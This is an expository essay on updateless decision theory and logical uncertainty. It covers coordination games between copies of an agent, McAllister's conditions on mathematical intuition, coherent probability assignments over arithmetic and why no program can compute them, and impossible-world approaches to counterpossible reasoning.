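The table is binary. It is accurate because the expected payoff from returning B is 10 in each run, which matches the actual payoff. It is also accurate under surgery, because changing run 1 alone would give AB, changing run 2 alone would give BA, and M gives probability 1 to each of these in the right row. A table that leads to AA also meets these conditions, so they do not distinguish a payoff of 20 from a payoff of 10. They exclude AB and BA, because in either case switching a single run could raise the payoff.

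The conditions have this effect in any game of this form. Accuracy makes the agent's expected utility for its real output equal to the real payoff. Counterfactual accuracy makes its expected utility for any other output equal to the payoff if only that run switched. Since the algorithm returns the output with the highest expected utility, an outcome can meet the conditions only if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no single run could do better by switching. In Dai's first game, every Nash equilibrium happens to be a best outcome. In the new game, the Nash equilibrium BB is only second best, and an agent can get from BB to AA only by changing both outputs together. UDT1.1 finds AA because it compares whole policies.

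*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a forum post about games in which all players share a utility function, prompted a related dispute. The post argues that if everyone in such a game follows updateless decision theory, the result is a Nash equilibrium that gives them all their highest possible expected utility. A player could therefore adopt the theory without assuming that the others have. One reply was that players who rely on Nash equilibria separately can end up in a poor one. Another was that the theory is not always best against players who have settled on something else. In the game above, for example, if run 2 will return B whatever happens, run 1 should also return B.

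The participants also discussed a game with almost the same payoffs. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. If both press button 1, each wins $100, and if both press button 2, each wins $200. If they press different buttons, they win nothing. One participant thought UDT1 could solve this game. As he understood it, UDT1 looks for proofs of statements such as "if every copy of me that sees this presses button 2, I get 200". The game gives Alice and Bob identical roles, so if they run the same algorithm on the same input, such a proof applies to both of them.

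The inferior solution meets McAllister's conditions only because the two runs receive different numbers as input. He defined surgery as a change to the algorithm's output on one input. If both runs received the same input, surgery would change both outputs together, and the agent would compare 20 for AA with 10 for BB.

The other participant in the exchange was not convinced that UDT1 solves the button game. He thought it could do so only by assuming a suitable correlation between Alice and Bob, and nobody had proposed a mechanism that would systematically lead an agent to believe in such correlations.

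McAllister's conditions do better in another of the button games. An experimenter tells Alice and Bob separately which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. If both obey, both win $500. If only one obeys, both win $100, and otherwise they win nothing. A player told to press button 1 cannot easily prove that obeying leads to $500, because the other player may have a different instruction. Suppose the instructions differ. If neither player obeys, one of them could raise the winnings from $0 to $100 by switching, and if only one obeys, the other could raise them from $100 to $500. The conditions are therefore met only when both obey.

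Dai's own game can also be changed to remove the tie, for example by having AB pay 20 and BA pay 10. The same discussion includes such a variant, without specific payoffs, to make the point that UDT1's trouble does not come from ties. There is still no obvious proof that returning A on input 1 leads to any particular utility. McAllister's conditions also allow the inferior outcome, BA, because changing either run alone would produce AA or BB, which both pay 0.

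McAllister doubted from the start that his conditions would generalise. He suspected that other problems would need something "far more subtle" than counterfactual accuracy, and said he would not be surprised by a game in which that condition excluded every winning UDT1 algorithm. The games above are not examples of this, because the condition allows the best outcome as well as the inferior one.

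Counterfactual Mugging does go that far if the predictor reads the agent's code instead of running it. This calculation is also original. Suppose the agent pays on heads and the predictor forecasts that it will, which gives an average of 5,050. Surgery on the agent's output leaves its source code unchanged, so if surgery made the agent refuse, the forecast would still be "pay" and the average would be 5,100. Counterfactual accuracy therefore requires the agent to expect 5,100 from refusing and 5,050 from paying, so it refuses, contradicting the assumption that it pays. This means no agent that pays can meet the condition. An agent that refuses can meet it, because it gets 100 when the predictor forecasts "refuse", and surgery that made it pay would lower this to 50.

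### One algorithm for every game

Nesov had a more basic complaint about the conditions. Two tables satisfy them in Dai's first game, and he asked which one the agent would have. He also asked why, if neither table was better, M should be certain of one outcome instead of spreading its probability over both.

McAllister answered that the person who builds the agent can choose. A builder could use an alphabetical rule to pick one of the two tables, and the resulting agent would win. A builder who could not decide would not produce an agent. Any builder who accepted McAllister's three conditions, and any others needed to settle on one table, would build a winning agent without knowing in advance which tables win.

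Nesov replied that a builder chooses a general algorithm, not the values of M for a particular game. Given any world program, possible history and proposed output, the algorithm estimates how plausible it is that the program would run that way. Its probabilities come from its own calculations and change if it has more time or memory. It could give a history probability 1 only if it had inferred that history, and Nesov did not see how it could do so from the description of Dai's game. Where the algorithm can't infer the result, it should be uncertain. It might still have information that makes one result slightly more likely, and he thought this could be enough to solve the game.

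A short calculation supports him. Suppose that on input 1, M gives probability r to run 2 returning B, whichever output the agent supposes for itself. Then

EU(A) = 20r

EU(B) = 20(1 − r)

The agent returns A on input 1 if r is above one half. Let s be the probability that M gives, on input 2, to run 1 returning A. The agent likewise returns B on input 2 if s is above one half. With r = s = 0.51, the better output in each run has expected utility 10.2 and the other has 9.8, and together the runs get 20. A very small departure from one half is enough, provided that it favours the same history in both runs. With r = 0.51 and s = 0.49, both runs return A and get nothing. With r = s = 0.5, every output has expected utility 10, and an alphabetical rule again makes both runs return A.

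The successful agent in this calculation fails all three of McAllister's conditions. Its M is not binary, and it expects 10.2 but gets 20. It also gives a probability of 0.51, not 1, to the history that would result from surgery on one run. Accuracy in McAllister's sense is reasonable for an agent that is certain of the result, but an uncertain agent will often get more or less than it expects. A general algorithm would need a different standard of accuracy that applies to probabilities between 0 and 1.

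McAllister's conditions are also hard to use while the agent is still deciding. Accuracy and counterfactual accuracy both refer to the algorithm's actual outputs, which the algorithm needs M to find. Someone with a complete table can check it against the conditions, as in the examples above, but the conditions don't include a method for calculating the table.

McAllister tried to restate what Nesov wanted as a single ideal mathematical intuition, defined by the nature of logical inference under limited computation. For a given game and amount of computing resources, this ideal would determine every value of M, so a builder could not choose between tables alphabetically. On this view, nobody can say whether M should be binary in Dai's game without first knowing what the ideal requires. Nesov answered "more or less". He saw no point in insisting on a single ideal, but he agreed that the criteria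 for choosing a mathematical intuition should not be specific to one game. He regarded what mathematical intuition is as a scientific problem, and expected that a better understanding would show some existing designs to be wrong.

### Agents with different preferences

Dai was less interested in whether McAllister's conditions worked for two copies than in whether they could be extended to games between different agents. If they could not, he suggested, the discussion was perhaps moot. He offered a harder game as a test. Two agents are identical except for their preferences. Both care about the same world program, so neither is uncertain about the other's source code, and neither can choose at random. Each returns C or D, with these payoffs:

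| | Second agent returns C | Second agent returns D |
|---|---|---|
| First agent returns C | 0 and 0 | 4 and 5 |
| First agent returns D | 5 and 4 | 0 and 0 |

The agents again have to return different outputs, but now they disagree about which agent should return which. UDT1.1 solved the original game because both copies ranked the policies the same way. Here the first agent gets the most if it returns D and the other returns C, and the second agent gets the most from the reverse. If each agent picks the pair of outputs it likes best and returns its own output from that pair, both return D and get nothing.

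McAllister's conditions do not settle the game either. If each agent's table has to meet them, two outcomes remain possible, (4, 5) and (5, 4), because in both of them either agent would get 0 if it alone switched. Dai saw no principled way to choose between them and suspected that the choice would have to depend on accidental details of how the agents were built.

Dai also wanted the same reasoning to give an intuitively correct answer in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In his version, each agent gets 3 if both return C and 1 if both return D. If they differ, the one that returns D gets 5 and the other gets 0. Switching from C to D raises an agent's payoff whatever the other agent returns, from 3 to 5 or from 0 to 1. With surgery on one agent at a time, McAllister's conditions therefore allow only the outcome in which both return D and get 1 each instead of 3.

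An alphabetical rule also becomes less reliable when the players do not share their code. In *What about when there are agents with difference source codes and different preferences?*, a discussion of Dai's game, a commenter imagined showing pictures of an aardvark and a wapiti to two people who speak different languages and paying them if they choose different animals. The two people might order the animals differently, so neither can rely on an alphabetical rule. Someone agreed in a reply that they cannot coordinate unless they can communicate, either by talking or by reading each other's source code. Dai's two agents can read each other's code, but they still disagree about which outcome is better.

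Nesov thought that choosing a policy in advance explained how two copies coordinate. Before they receive their numbers, there is a single agent, and its decision controls both copies. Two players who were never the same agent have no such common starting point. Since people can pose a coordination problem to agents with nothing in common, he expected that each agent could reach a solution from its own position. He did not have such a solution, and thought that finding one would take a much better understanding of how agents explore the consequences of their choices.

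*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* draws a different conclusion, that decision theory should not be expected to solve every game. The post covers games in which all players have the same utility function, and suggests extending the theory to games in which some group of players can jointly secure the highest possible expected utility for each of its members. Even this extension excludes Dai's harder game, because the two agents cannot both get 5. It also excludes the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players likewise cannot both get their highest payoff. The post calls it "a bit worrying" to leave out a perfectly symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, but favors leaving such cases to a theory of bargaining.

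*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* treats the choice among several equilibria as an open problem for updateless agents, and asks how two such agents could predict and trust each other. Most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium assume that they play the game repeatedly and learn from the results. The repetition can be real or, in fictitious play, imagined. Dai's agents each choose only once, so any repetition would have to happen in their reasoning about each other's code.

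## Coherent probabilities for mathematics, and why no program can compute them

Nesov wanted criteria for M that apply to every game. Coherence is an obvious candidate because it applies to any set of sentences, whatever they are about. A coherent probability assignment obeys the probability axioms and respects all logical relations among the sentences.

### Probabilities on sentences and weights on models

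Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, defines coherence by three conditions. Let P give a number from 0 to 1 to every sentence of a formal language. P is coherent if:

- P(A) = 1 whenever A is a logical truth, such as "0 = 0".
- P(A) = P(B) whenever A and B are logically equivalent.
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) for all sentences A and B.

For mathematics, the reasoner also gives probability 1 to a set of axioms, commonly those of Peano arithmetic. These describe addition and multiplication of whole numbers and allow proofs by induction. Peano arithmetic can also describe programs, because a single number can encode every step of a finite run.

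Coherence then makes the reasoner logically omniscient. If A implies B, then A is equivalent to "B and A", so the third condition gives P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A). So P(B) is at least P(A), and if A has probability 1, so does B. The same holds for a theorem that needs several axioms, because the conjunction of finitely many sentences with probability 1 also has probability 1.

A model of a theory is an interpretation of its symbols that makes all its axioms true. Suppose P gives probability 1 to every axiom of a theory. Then P is coherent exactly when there is a probability measure over the theory's models such that P(A) is the total probability of the models in which A is true. Yuan a little tentatively attributes this theorem to the logician Haim Gaifman. In *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964), Gaifman studied probabilities on the sentences of first-order languages, which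 can express "for every number" and "for some number".

A small case shows how the theorem works. Let A be "every number has property Q" and let B be "0 has property Q". A implies B, so no model makes A true and B false. The models fall into three groups, which might have these weights:

| A | B | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.2 |
| false | true | 0.3 |
| false | false | 0.5 |

Adding the rows gives P(A) = 0.2 and P(B) = 0.5. Any weights that add up to 1 also give coherent probabilities, because equivalent sentences are true in the same models, and the models of A divide into those where B is true and those where B is false.

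For the other direction, *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) starts from a coherent P and lists all the sentences of the language. The first n sentences have 2^n combinations of true and false. P gives each combination a probability, with 0 for the contradictory ones, and the probabilities sum to 1. Each new sentence splits every combination into two, whose probabilities add up to the old one. If an infinite sequence of these true-or-false choices is not contradictory at any finite stage, it has a model. By a standard theorem about measures, the probabilities of the finite combinations then extend to a single measure over models.

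A coherent reasoner who is certain of Peano arithmetic can still be uncertain about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Yuan describes this as uncertainty about which model is the "true" natural numbers. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is true in some of its models and false in others. A reasoner who accepts this sentence can condition on it and drop the models where it is false. But the digits of pi are the same in every model, so a coherent reasoner must already be certain of them.

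### The betting argument and Savage's difficulty

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended coherence with an argument about betting. It has four premises:

1. A reasoner's probability for a claim is the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true.
2. If she would accept each of several trades alone, she would accept them all together.
3. If someone can choose trades at her prices that lose her money in every possible case, her prices are irrational.
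4. The possible cases are the models of the axioms she accepts.

Suppose she prices a ticket on A at 60 cents and tickets on "A and B" and "A and not B" at 25 cents each. A bookmaker sells her the first ticket and buys the other two from her. She pays 60 cents and receives 50. If A is true, she collects $1 on her ticket and pays $1 on one of the two she sold. If A is false, no ticket pays. She loses 10 cents either way.

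Gaifman's theorem shows why coherent prices avoid such losses. A coherent price is a ticket's average payout over the models, weighted by the models' probabilities. Her average gain from any set of trades at these prices is therefore zero, so the trades cannot lose money in every model.

The first two premises are open to dispute even for bets on dice. Someone might ask more to sell a ticket than she would pay for it, or pay less for a second ticket after buying the first. Logical uncertainty raises a separate problem with the fourth premise.

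If the programmer's week-long program will print 1, her ticket pays $1 in every model of Peano arithmetic. She then loses 50 cents in every possible case if she sells it for 50 cents, so her price is irrational by the argument's standard. If the program will print 0, she loses the same amount in every possible case by buying the ticket at that price.

The statistician Leonard Savage raised this difficulty in 1967 with the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Incoherence of this kind can also go unnoticed for centuries. In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Abram Demski quotes Gaifman's example of Marin Mersenne, who believed in the seventeenth century that 2^67 − 1 is prime. It equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, so this belief, together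 with his other beliefs about multiplication and primes, implied that 0 = 1.

The bookmaker who exploits the prices of 60, 25 and 25 cents needs no information that the reasoner lacks. But to be sure of profiting from the programmer, he has to know whether to buy or sell, which takes a week's computation. The betting argument counts both kinds of loss as equally irrational because its fourth premise leaves out the computation needed to find out which cases are possible.

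### Three responses to Savage

In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) restate Savage's challenge as the question of how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn just by thinking or computing. They describe two existing responses and propose another.

One response is to relax the rule that anyone with probabilities for A and B must also have probabilities for all their logical combinations. Gaifman later proposed a system, summarised by Demski, that gives probabilities only to a finite set of sentences. These probabilities have to respect a deduction only if every step of it is in the set. The programmer can then keep her probability of 1/2 as long as the set leaves out some of the steps needed to work out the printed digit. Ian Hacking and Jaakko Hintikka similarly weakened the standard for what counts as possible.

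The other response comes from I. J. Good, who imagined a "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who keeps information from the statistician. The assistant might choose a position in the second million digits of pi and, without revealing it, ask for the probability that the digit there is a 7. The position is then an ordinary unknown, like the fall of a die. But someone who knows the position must ignore it to use this method, which violates the principle that she should use all her evidence. The method doesn't remove logical uncertainty either, because if every position is equally likely, the coherent probability is the exact share of sevens among those million digits, which is also a logical fact.

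Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane propose using rates of incoherence, an idea from 1999, as a guide for uncertainty about logic and mathematics. A rate of incoherence compares the loss a bookmaker can guarantee with the size of the bets. One simple version divides the loss by the total face value of the tickets. The reasoner who gave 70% to each of the two outputs of `prg` loses at least 40 cents on her two $1 tickets, a rate of 0.2. If she lowers both prices to 60 cents, she is still incoherent, but her guaranteed loss falls to 20 cents and her rate to 0.1.

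For a digit of pi, a reasoner's rate depends on which facts the bookmaker may use. Suppose the digit is a 7 and the reasoner prices the tickets on all ten digits at 10 cents each. A bookmaker who knows the digit buys the ticket on 7 for 10 cents and collects $1, so the reasoner's rate is 0.9. Someone who blindly guesses 7, pricing that ticket at $1 and the others at nothing, has a rate of 0. If the bookmaker may use only the fact that exactly one of the ten tickets will pay, both have a rate of 0. To use the measure as a guide, a reasoner has to decide which logical facts to let the bookmaker use. If she allows all of them, a lucky guess gets a better rate than a sensible estimate.

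### Why a program cannot compute coherent probabilities

No program, even with unlimited time and memory, can compute a coherent P that gives probability 1 to the axioms of Peano arithmetic.

Suppose there were such a program. Given a sentence and a margin of error, it would return the sentence's probability to within that margin. Another program could use it to build a collection of sentences as follows:

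1. List all the sentences of arithmetic in order of length, and start with an empty collection.
2. Let C be the conjunction of all the sentences in the collection so far, or "0 = 0" if there are none. C has positive probability.
3. Take the next sentence A on the list. By coherence, P(C) = P(C and A) + P(C and not A), so at least one of the two terms is positive.
4. Estimate both terms with smaller and smaller margins of error until one estimate is larger than its margin. That term must be positive. Add A or "not A" to the collection accordingly.
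5. Return to step 2.

Step 4 always ends, because the estimates of a positive number eventually show that it is positive. The program never has to establish that a probability is exactly zero, which it could not do from estimates alone.

The collection is complete because it contains either A or "not A" for every sentence A. It is consistent because a contradiction would follow from finitely many of its sentences, and their conjunction would then have probability 0. The program keeps only conjunctions with positive probability. The collection also includes all the axioms, because the negation of an axiom has probability 0 and never passes step 4. The program can determine whether a given sentence is in the collection by running until it reaches that sentence.

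The program therefore computes a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic. J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936, strengthening Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that this is impossible. A short program shows why. Let `contains` be the test for whether a sentence is in the collection, and let D be:

```
def D():
    return 0 if contains("D() returns 1") else 1
```

A standard construction lets a program refer to its own code in this way. `contains` always finishes, so D does too, and the steps of D's run can be turned into a proof in Peano arithmetic of what D returns. The collection is complete and consistent and includes the axioms, so it includes everything that Peano arithmetic proves. If it contains "D() returns 1", then D returns 0, so the collection also contains the negation of that sentence and is inconsistent. If it does not contain "D() returns 1", then D returns 1,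 so the collection lacks a sentence that Peano arithmetic proves. Both cases are impossible, so no program can compute P.

The proof rules out a program that computes a single coherent assignment, but not one that keeps revising its probabilities and approaches coherence in the limit, as the program in *Logical Induction* does.

### Demski's random theories

Coherent assignments do exist, even though no program can compute them. Demski defined one by an imaginary process that builds a theory at random:

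1. Draw a random sentence from a grammar that makes shorter sentences more likely.
2. Discard the sentence if it contradicts those already in the theory, and otherwise add it.
3. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ever enters the theory. For arithmetic, the theory can start with the Peano axioms.

As a small example, suppose the process draws only from the four sentences A, "not A", B and "not B", with equal probability. As before, A is "every number has property Q" and B is "0 has property Q".

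| First sentence drawn | What the theory settles on |
|---|---|
| A | A and B |
| not A | "not A and B" or "not A and not B", equally likely |
| B | "A and B" or "not A and B", equally likely |
| not B | not A and not B |

"A and B" has probability 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. "Not A and B" has probability 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, and "not A and not B" has probability 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8. So P(A) = 3/8 and P(B) = 5/8. A is no more probable than B, even though the process was equally likely to draw either.

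Demski proved that the full process is coherent. A provable sentence never contradicts the theory, so it eventually enters with probability 1, while a refutable sentence can never enter. If A is in the theory and implies B, nothing can rule B out, so B also enters eventually. Every consistent sentence has a positive probability because it might be drawn first.

A program cannot carry out the second step exactly, because no general method can determine whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation runs in rounds. In round t, it adds random sentences to a theory one at a time, searches for a contradiction for time t after each addition, and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. The round ends when the theory contains either the sentence whose probability is being estimated or its negation. The share of rounds that end with the sentence rather than its negation approaches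 the sentence's probability, because every contradiction takes only a finite time to find and later rounds search for longer.

But the approximation can't have a computable error bound. If the version that starts from Peano arithmetic had one, a program could compute the probabilities to any accuracy, which the proof above rules out. So nobody running the approximation can know in general how close its current figure is to the probability it approximates.

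At any given round, the approximation also treats a theorem with a very long proof like any other sentence it cannot yet prove, which Demski saw as an advantage. For example, if "every number has property Q" is provable but the proof is too long to find, the sentence's estimated probability will still tend to rise as the reasoner finds more numbers with the property. This is closer to how people reason about conjectures than assigning the sentence probability 1, as coherence requires. The approximation thus helps with logical uncertainty only at stages when it is incoherent.

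*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of forum posts, describes a later version of the process, by Demski, Benja Fallenstein and the series' writer, that samples Turing machines instead of sentences. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this version, when applied to empirical questions, lacks the good properties of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. The argument is a proof sketch, and its writer admits that it has a gap at the end.

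### Learning a general law from its instances

Demski acknowledged a weakness in his assignment. As a reasoner sees more and more numbers with property Q, the probability that every number has it need not approach 1. The random theory might contain "0 has Q", "1 has Q" and so on for every number, but also "some number lacks Q". No finite part of this theory is contradictory, so it has a model. The model includes elements besides 0, 1, 2 and so on, and one of these lacks Q.

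Hutter and colleagues avoid this with a requirement that they call the Gaifman condition. The probability that every number has Q must be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that all the numbers from 0 to n have it. If this limit is positive, learning follows from the definition of conditional probability:

P(all have Q | 0 to n have Q) = P(all have Q) / P(0 to n have Q)

As n grows, the denominator falls towards the numerator, so the ratio approaches 1. For example, suppose a reasoner gives probability 0.01 to a law that all ravens are black, and otherwise treats the colour of each raven as the toss of a fair coin. After ten black ravens, the probability of the law is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/1,024), or about 91%. After twenty, it is above 99.9%. A reasoner who treats the colours only as coin tosses gives the law probability 0 and can never learn it. She still gives probability 1/2 to the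 next raven being black, however many black ravens she has seen.

Hutter and colleagues therefore also require positive probability for every sentence that has a "separating" model. In such a model, if two functions differ, they differ on something the language can name. The model in which only an unnamed extra number lacks Q is therefore excluded. They proved that an assignment meets both requirements exactly when it can learn every general law that has a separating model.

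Their construction lists all the sentences that have a separating model and chooses one such model for each. The model for the ith sentence gets the weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and sum to 1. The probability of any sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true. Every sentence on the list has positive probability, because its own model has positive weight. The construction works in higher-order logic, which allows general claims about properties and functions as well as individual objects.

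No program can carry out this construction, because no program can determine which sentences belong on the list. Hutter and colleagues point out that an approximation needs only part of the list. The models after the first 100 have a total weight of 1/101, so ignoring them changes no probability by more than 0.01. That reduces the task to finitely many questions, but no program can answer questions of this kind in general. The paper leaves open how to design a practical approximation.

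If the Peano axioms have probability 1, the Gaifman condition also gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one, including those that Peano arithmetic cannot settle. Calculation settles every claim about particular numbers. If some number has Q, that instance has probability 1, so "some number has Q" does too. If no number has Q, every instance has probability 0, so the limit that gives the probability of "some number has Q" is also 0. The same reasoning applies, step by step, to sentences with more uses of "every" and "some".

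Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, obtain this result in a language that combines arithmetic with empirical claims. Their models all contain the ordinary whole numbers and differ only in empirical facts, such as whether the thirteenth toss of a coin lands heads. They call an assignment dogmatic to the extent that it gives probability 0 to consistent sentences, because no evidence can raise a probability from 0. They prove that less dogmatic assignments need more complex definitions.

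Demski's program produces estimates that converge to his probabilities. No program can do this for an assignment that satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives the Peano axioms probability 1. Such a program's estimates would eventually separate all the truths of arithmetic from the falsehoods, and logicians have proved that no program can do so, even if it may change its answer for each sentence any finite number of times.

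### What coherence does to M

M assigns probabilities to execution histories. Suppose M is coherent and treats Peano arithmetic and the source code of the world programs as certain. If a program finishes, Peano arithmetic can prove exactly how it runs. The actual history therefore gets probability 1, and every history that contradicts it gets 0, even one that the agent would need a century of computing to refute. Some uncertainty can remain about programs that never finish, such as one that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. The axioms cannot refute the history in which the program finds one, so M may give that history a positive probability, unless M also meets the Gaifman condition.

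In the ticket example, suppose the slow program will print 1 and the agent will buy. The agent needed to judge that, if it buys, it has a probability of 1/2 of gaining 60 cents and 1/2 of losing 40. The coherent probabilities are instead 1 and 0, which the agent could know only after a week of computing.

An agent also cannot in general compute coherent probabilities for its own output. Suppose an agent S estimates the coherent probability that it will return "buy" to within 0.1, then returns "refuse" if the estimate is above one half and "buy" otherwise. S finishes, so the probability must be 0 or 1. But if it is 1, S returns "refuse", and if it is 0, S returns "buy", so both values are wrong.

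Coherence creates a worse problem for outputs the agent does not return. If the agent will buy, "S returns 'refuse'" has probability 0, so the usual formula for conditional probability divides by zero. Adding "S returns 'refuse'" to the axioms does not help, because the enlarged theory is contradictory. It has no models, so by Gaifman's theorem no coherent assignment gives all its axioms probability 1. In Counterfactual Mugging, an agent that will pay therefore has no value for q, the probability of a favourable forecast if it refuses, and cannot check whether p − q is above 0.01. To compare paying with refusing, it has to give positive probability to histories that coherence excludes.

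## Execution histories that contain a contradiction

An updateless agent needs a separate set of probabilities for every output it could return, but a coherent measure can supply only one of these sets. Four premises lead to this result:

1. A deterministic algorithm returns only one output on a given input.
2. Any history in which the algorithm returns a different output contradicts its source code.
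3. A coherent measure that treats the source code as certain gives probability 0 to every history that contradicts it.
4. For each output the agent considers, the probabilities in M must add up to 1.

If an agent will pay in Counterfactual Mugging, a coherent measure assigns a total probability of 0 to the histories in which the agent refuses. But M must assign those histories a total probability of 1 under the supposition that the agent refuses. The agent therefore cannot obtain M by conditioning a coherent measure on its own output.

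Most of M concerns execution histories that contain a contradiction. An agent that chooses among the 1,024 policies for ten inputs and two outputs will follow only one, so the expected utilities of the other 1,023 come entirely from contradictory histories. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call suppositions like "the agent refuses" counterpossibles when logic rules them out. They argue that a decision theory for agents that are part of their environment needs an account of counterpossibles.

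Each premise suggests a way out:

- Someone who rejects premise 1 can let the agent choose at random, so that every output has a positive probability.
- Someone who rejects premise 2 can read "the agent refuses" as a supposition about an agent with different source code, which the history would then fit.
- Someone who rejects premise 3 can give contradictory histories positive probability, either because the agent has not yet refuted them or because its prior deliberately ignores mathematics.
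- Someone who rejects premise 4 can give probabilities only for the output the agent really returns. The agent then has nothing to compare that output with.

Dai's proposal rejects premise 3, because M covers every history that might occur as far as the agent knows.

### Why a contradiction implies everything

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Logicians call this explosion, and it makes contradictory histories hard to reason about. Suppose the agent's code implies that S("heads") returns "pay", and the agent supposes that it returns "refuse". Let Z be any statement at all, such as "the final balance is $1,000,000". The agent can then argue:

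1. S returns "pay", according to the code.
2. Therefore S returns "pay" or Z is true.
3. S does not return "pay", according to the supposition.
4. Therefore Z is true.

Step 2 is valid because an "or" statement needs only one true part. Step 4 is valid because step 3 rules out the other part. If Z is instead "the final balance is −$1,000,000", the same argument proves that too, so the supposition gives the agent no way to estimate what refusing is worth.

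The programmer with the 40-cent ticket faces the same problem. She gives probability 1/2 to each of the two digits her program might print, and one of these results contradicts the code. The false result and the code together imply that the ticket pays $1 billion. If she made every consequence at least as probable as the claim that implies it, she would give at least 1/2 to winning $1 billion and value the ticket at $500 million or more. She would also have to give at least 1/2 to losing $1 billion. She does neither in practice, because she does not know which result is false and cannot carry out the derivation. Anyone who gives contradictory histories positive probability therefore also has to limit what can be inferred from them.

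### Worlds that only look possible

In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, Hintikka (1975) allowed for beliefs that logic rules out. Since 1962 he had analysed belief using possible worlds, so that a person believes a claim if it is true in every world that, as far as she can tell, might be the actual one. If all these worlds obey logic, she is logically omniscient, and Hintikka agreed that real people obviously are not.

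His remedy was to add impossible worlds, which violate logic but "look possible and hence must be admissible as epistemic alternatives". For example, a person may accept the Peano axioms and doubt Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Even if the axioms imply the conjecture, the axioms can be true and the conjecture false in some of the worlds she considers.

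Hazen points out in *Possible Worlds* that Hintikka's paper has a companion by Veikko Rantala on "urn models". An ordinary model has a fixed stock of objects, but in an urn model the stock can change from one draw to the next. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn, puts it back and draws again. The claims "some ball available for the first draw is red" and "whichever ball comes first, no ball available for the second draw is red" contradict each other if the contents of the urn stay the same. If somebody replaces the red balls with white ones between the draws, both are true. A person who thinks about only one draw at a time cannot tell the two situations apart.

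In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring restate Hintikka's idea in terms of probability. A person's probability for a claim is the total probability of the worlds, possible or impossible, in which the claim is true. So the programmer can give probability 1/2 to a world where `slow()` returns 1 and 1/2 to a world where it returns 0. One of these worlds is impossible, but she need not be a billionaire in it, because not everything that a contradiction implies has to be true there.

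### Possibility relative to a reasoner

In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed making possibility depend on what a person has worked out. A claim is personally possible for her if she does not know it is false. She has to assign B at least as high a probability as A only when "A and not B" is no longer personally possible.

*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) develops this into a general account of coherence. A world is personally possible for someone until her experience, reasoning or some other mental process has ruled it out. The betting argument then counts against her prices only if they lose money in every world that is personally possible for her. A theorem of de Finetti shows that the prices that avoid such losses are the weighted averages of the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) in those worlds. Premise 3 therefore holds for someone who has ruled out every contradictory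 world, but not for people in general.

Pettigrew's example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact the sentence "A or B". A person who has not noticed how the sentences are related has eight personally possible worlds, one for each combination of truth values. The more relations she notices, the fewer worlds remain:

| What she has noticed | Worlds left | What coherence requires |
|---|---|---|
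| Nothing | 8 | P(A), P(B) and P(C) each lie between 0 and 1 |
| C is "A or B" | 4 | P(C) is at least P(A) and at least P(B), but no more than P(A) + P(B) |
| C is "A or B", and A excludes B | 3 | P(C) = P(A) + P(B) |

A reasoner who hasn't noticed that a statement C is "A or B" can give A a probability of 0.9 and C a probability of 0.1. Once she notices, she can no longer assign these probabilities, because "A or B" must be at least as probable as A.

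The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci worried that standards of this kind are empty, because for any proposition, there might be somebody who has not worked it out. Pettigrew replies that the standard can still constrain each person. Pettigrew himself has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so he has ruled out the worlds where this fails, and the standard requires him to be certain of it. He could still break the standard if some malfunction left him assigning it a probability of 0.5 after the proof.

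Skipper and Bjerring think Hacking's version requires too little. Hacking called personal entailment a "degenerate concept with no closure conditions" because he feared that any such condition would lead back towards omniscience. He thought people would still have a reason to think carefully, because a bookmaker who knows no more than they do could exploit obvious mistakes. Ellery Eells objected that if a person were unaware of an incoherence in her beliefs, the bookmaker would be unaware of it too, so she would count as rational however obvious the incoherence was.

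Pettigrew's reply to Dogramaci does not answer Eells, because it addresses only how people's probabilities should change once they have ruled out worlds. It leaves open how people rule worlds out, and M needs an answer to that question. If an agent has the code of `predict` but never looks at it, all the forecasts remain personally possible for it, and any values of p and q are coherent.

### Too little structure or too much

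Impossible worlds raise the same problem. If nothing restricts them, a world can make "A and B" true and A false. A person whose worlds are all like this gives probability 1 to "A and B" and 0 to A. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, notes that worlds in which "anything goes" easily represent reasoners who cannot make even the simplest deductions. It is harder to represent a reasoner who can make some deductions but not all. For M, unrestricted worlds would allow a history in which `predict` simply runs S, S returns "pay", and the forecast is "refuse".

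Another approach requires impossible worlds to obey a weaker logic. In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not imply everything. One way to build such a logic is to let a sentence be both true and false in the same world. Suppose a reasoner spreads her probability over three kinds of world:

| Status of A | Weight |
|---|---|
| true only | 0.5 |
| false only | 0.3 |
| both true and false | 0.2 |

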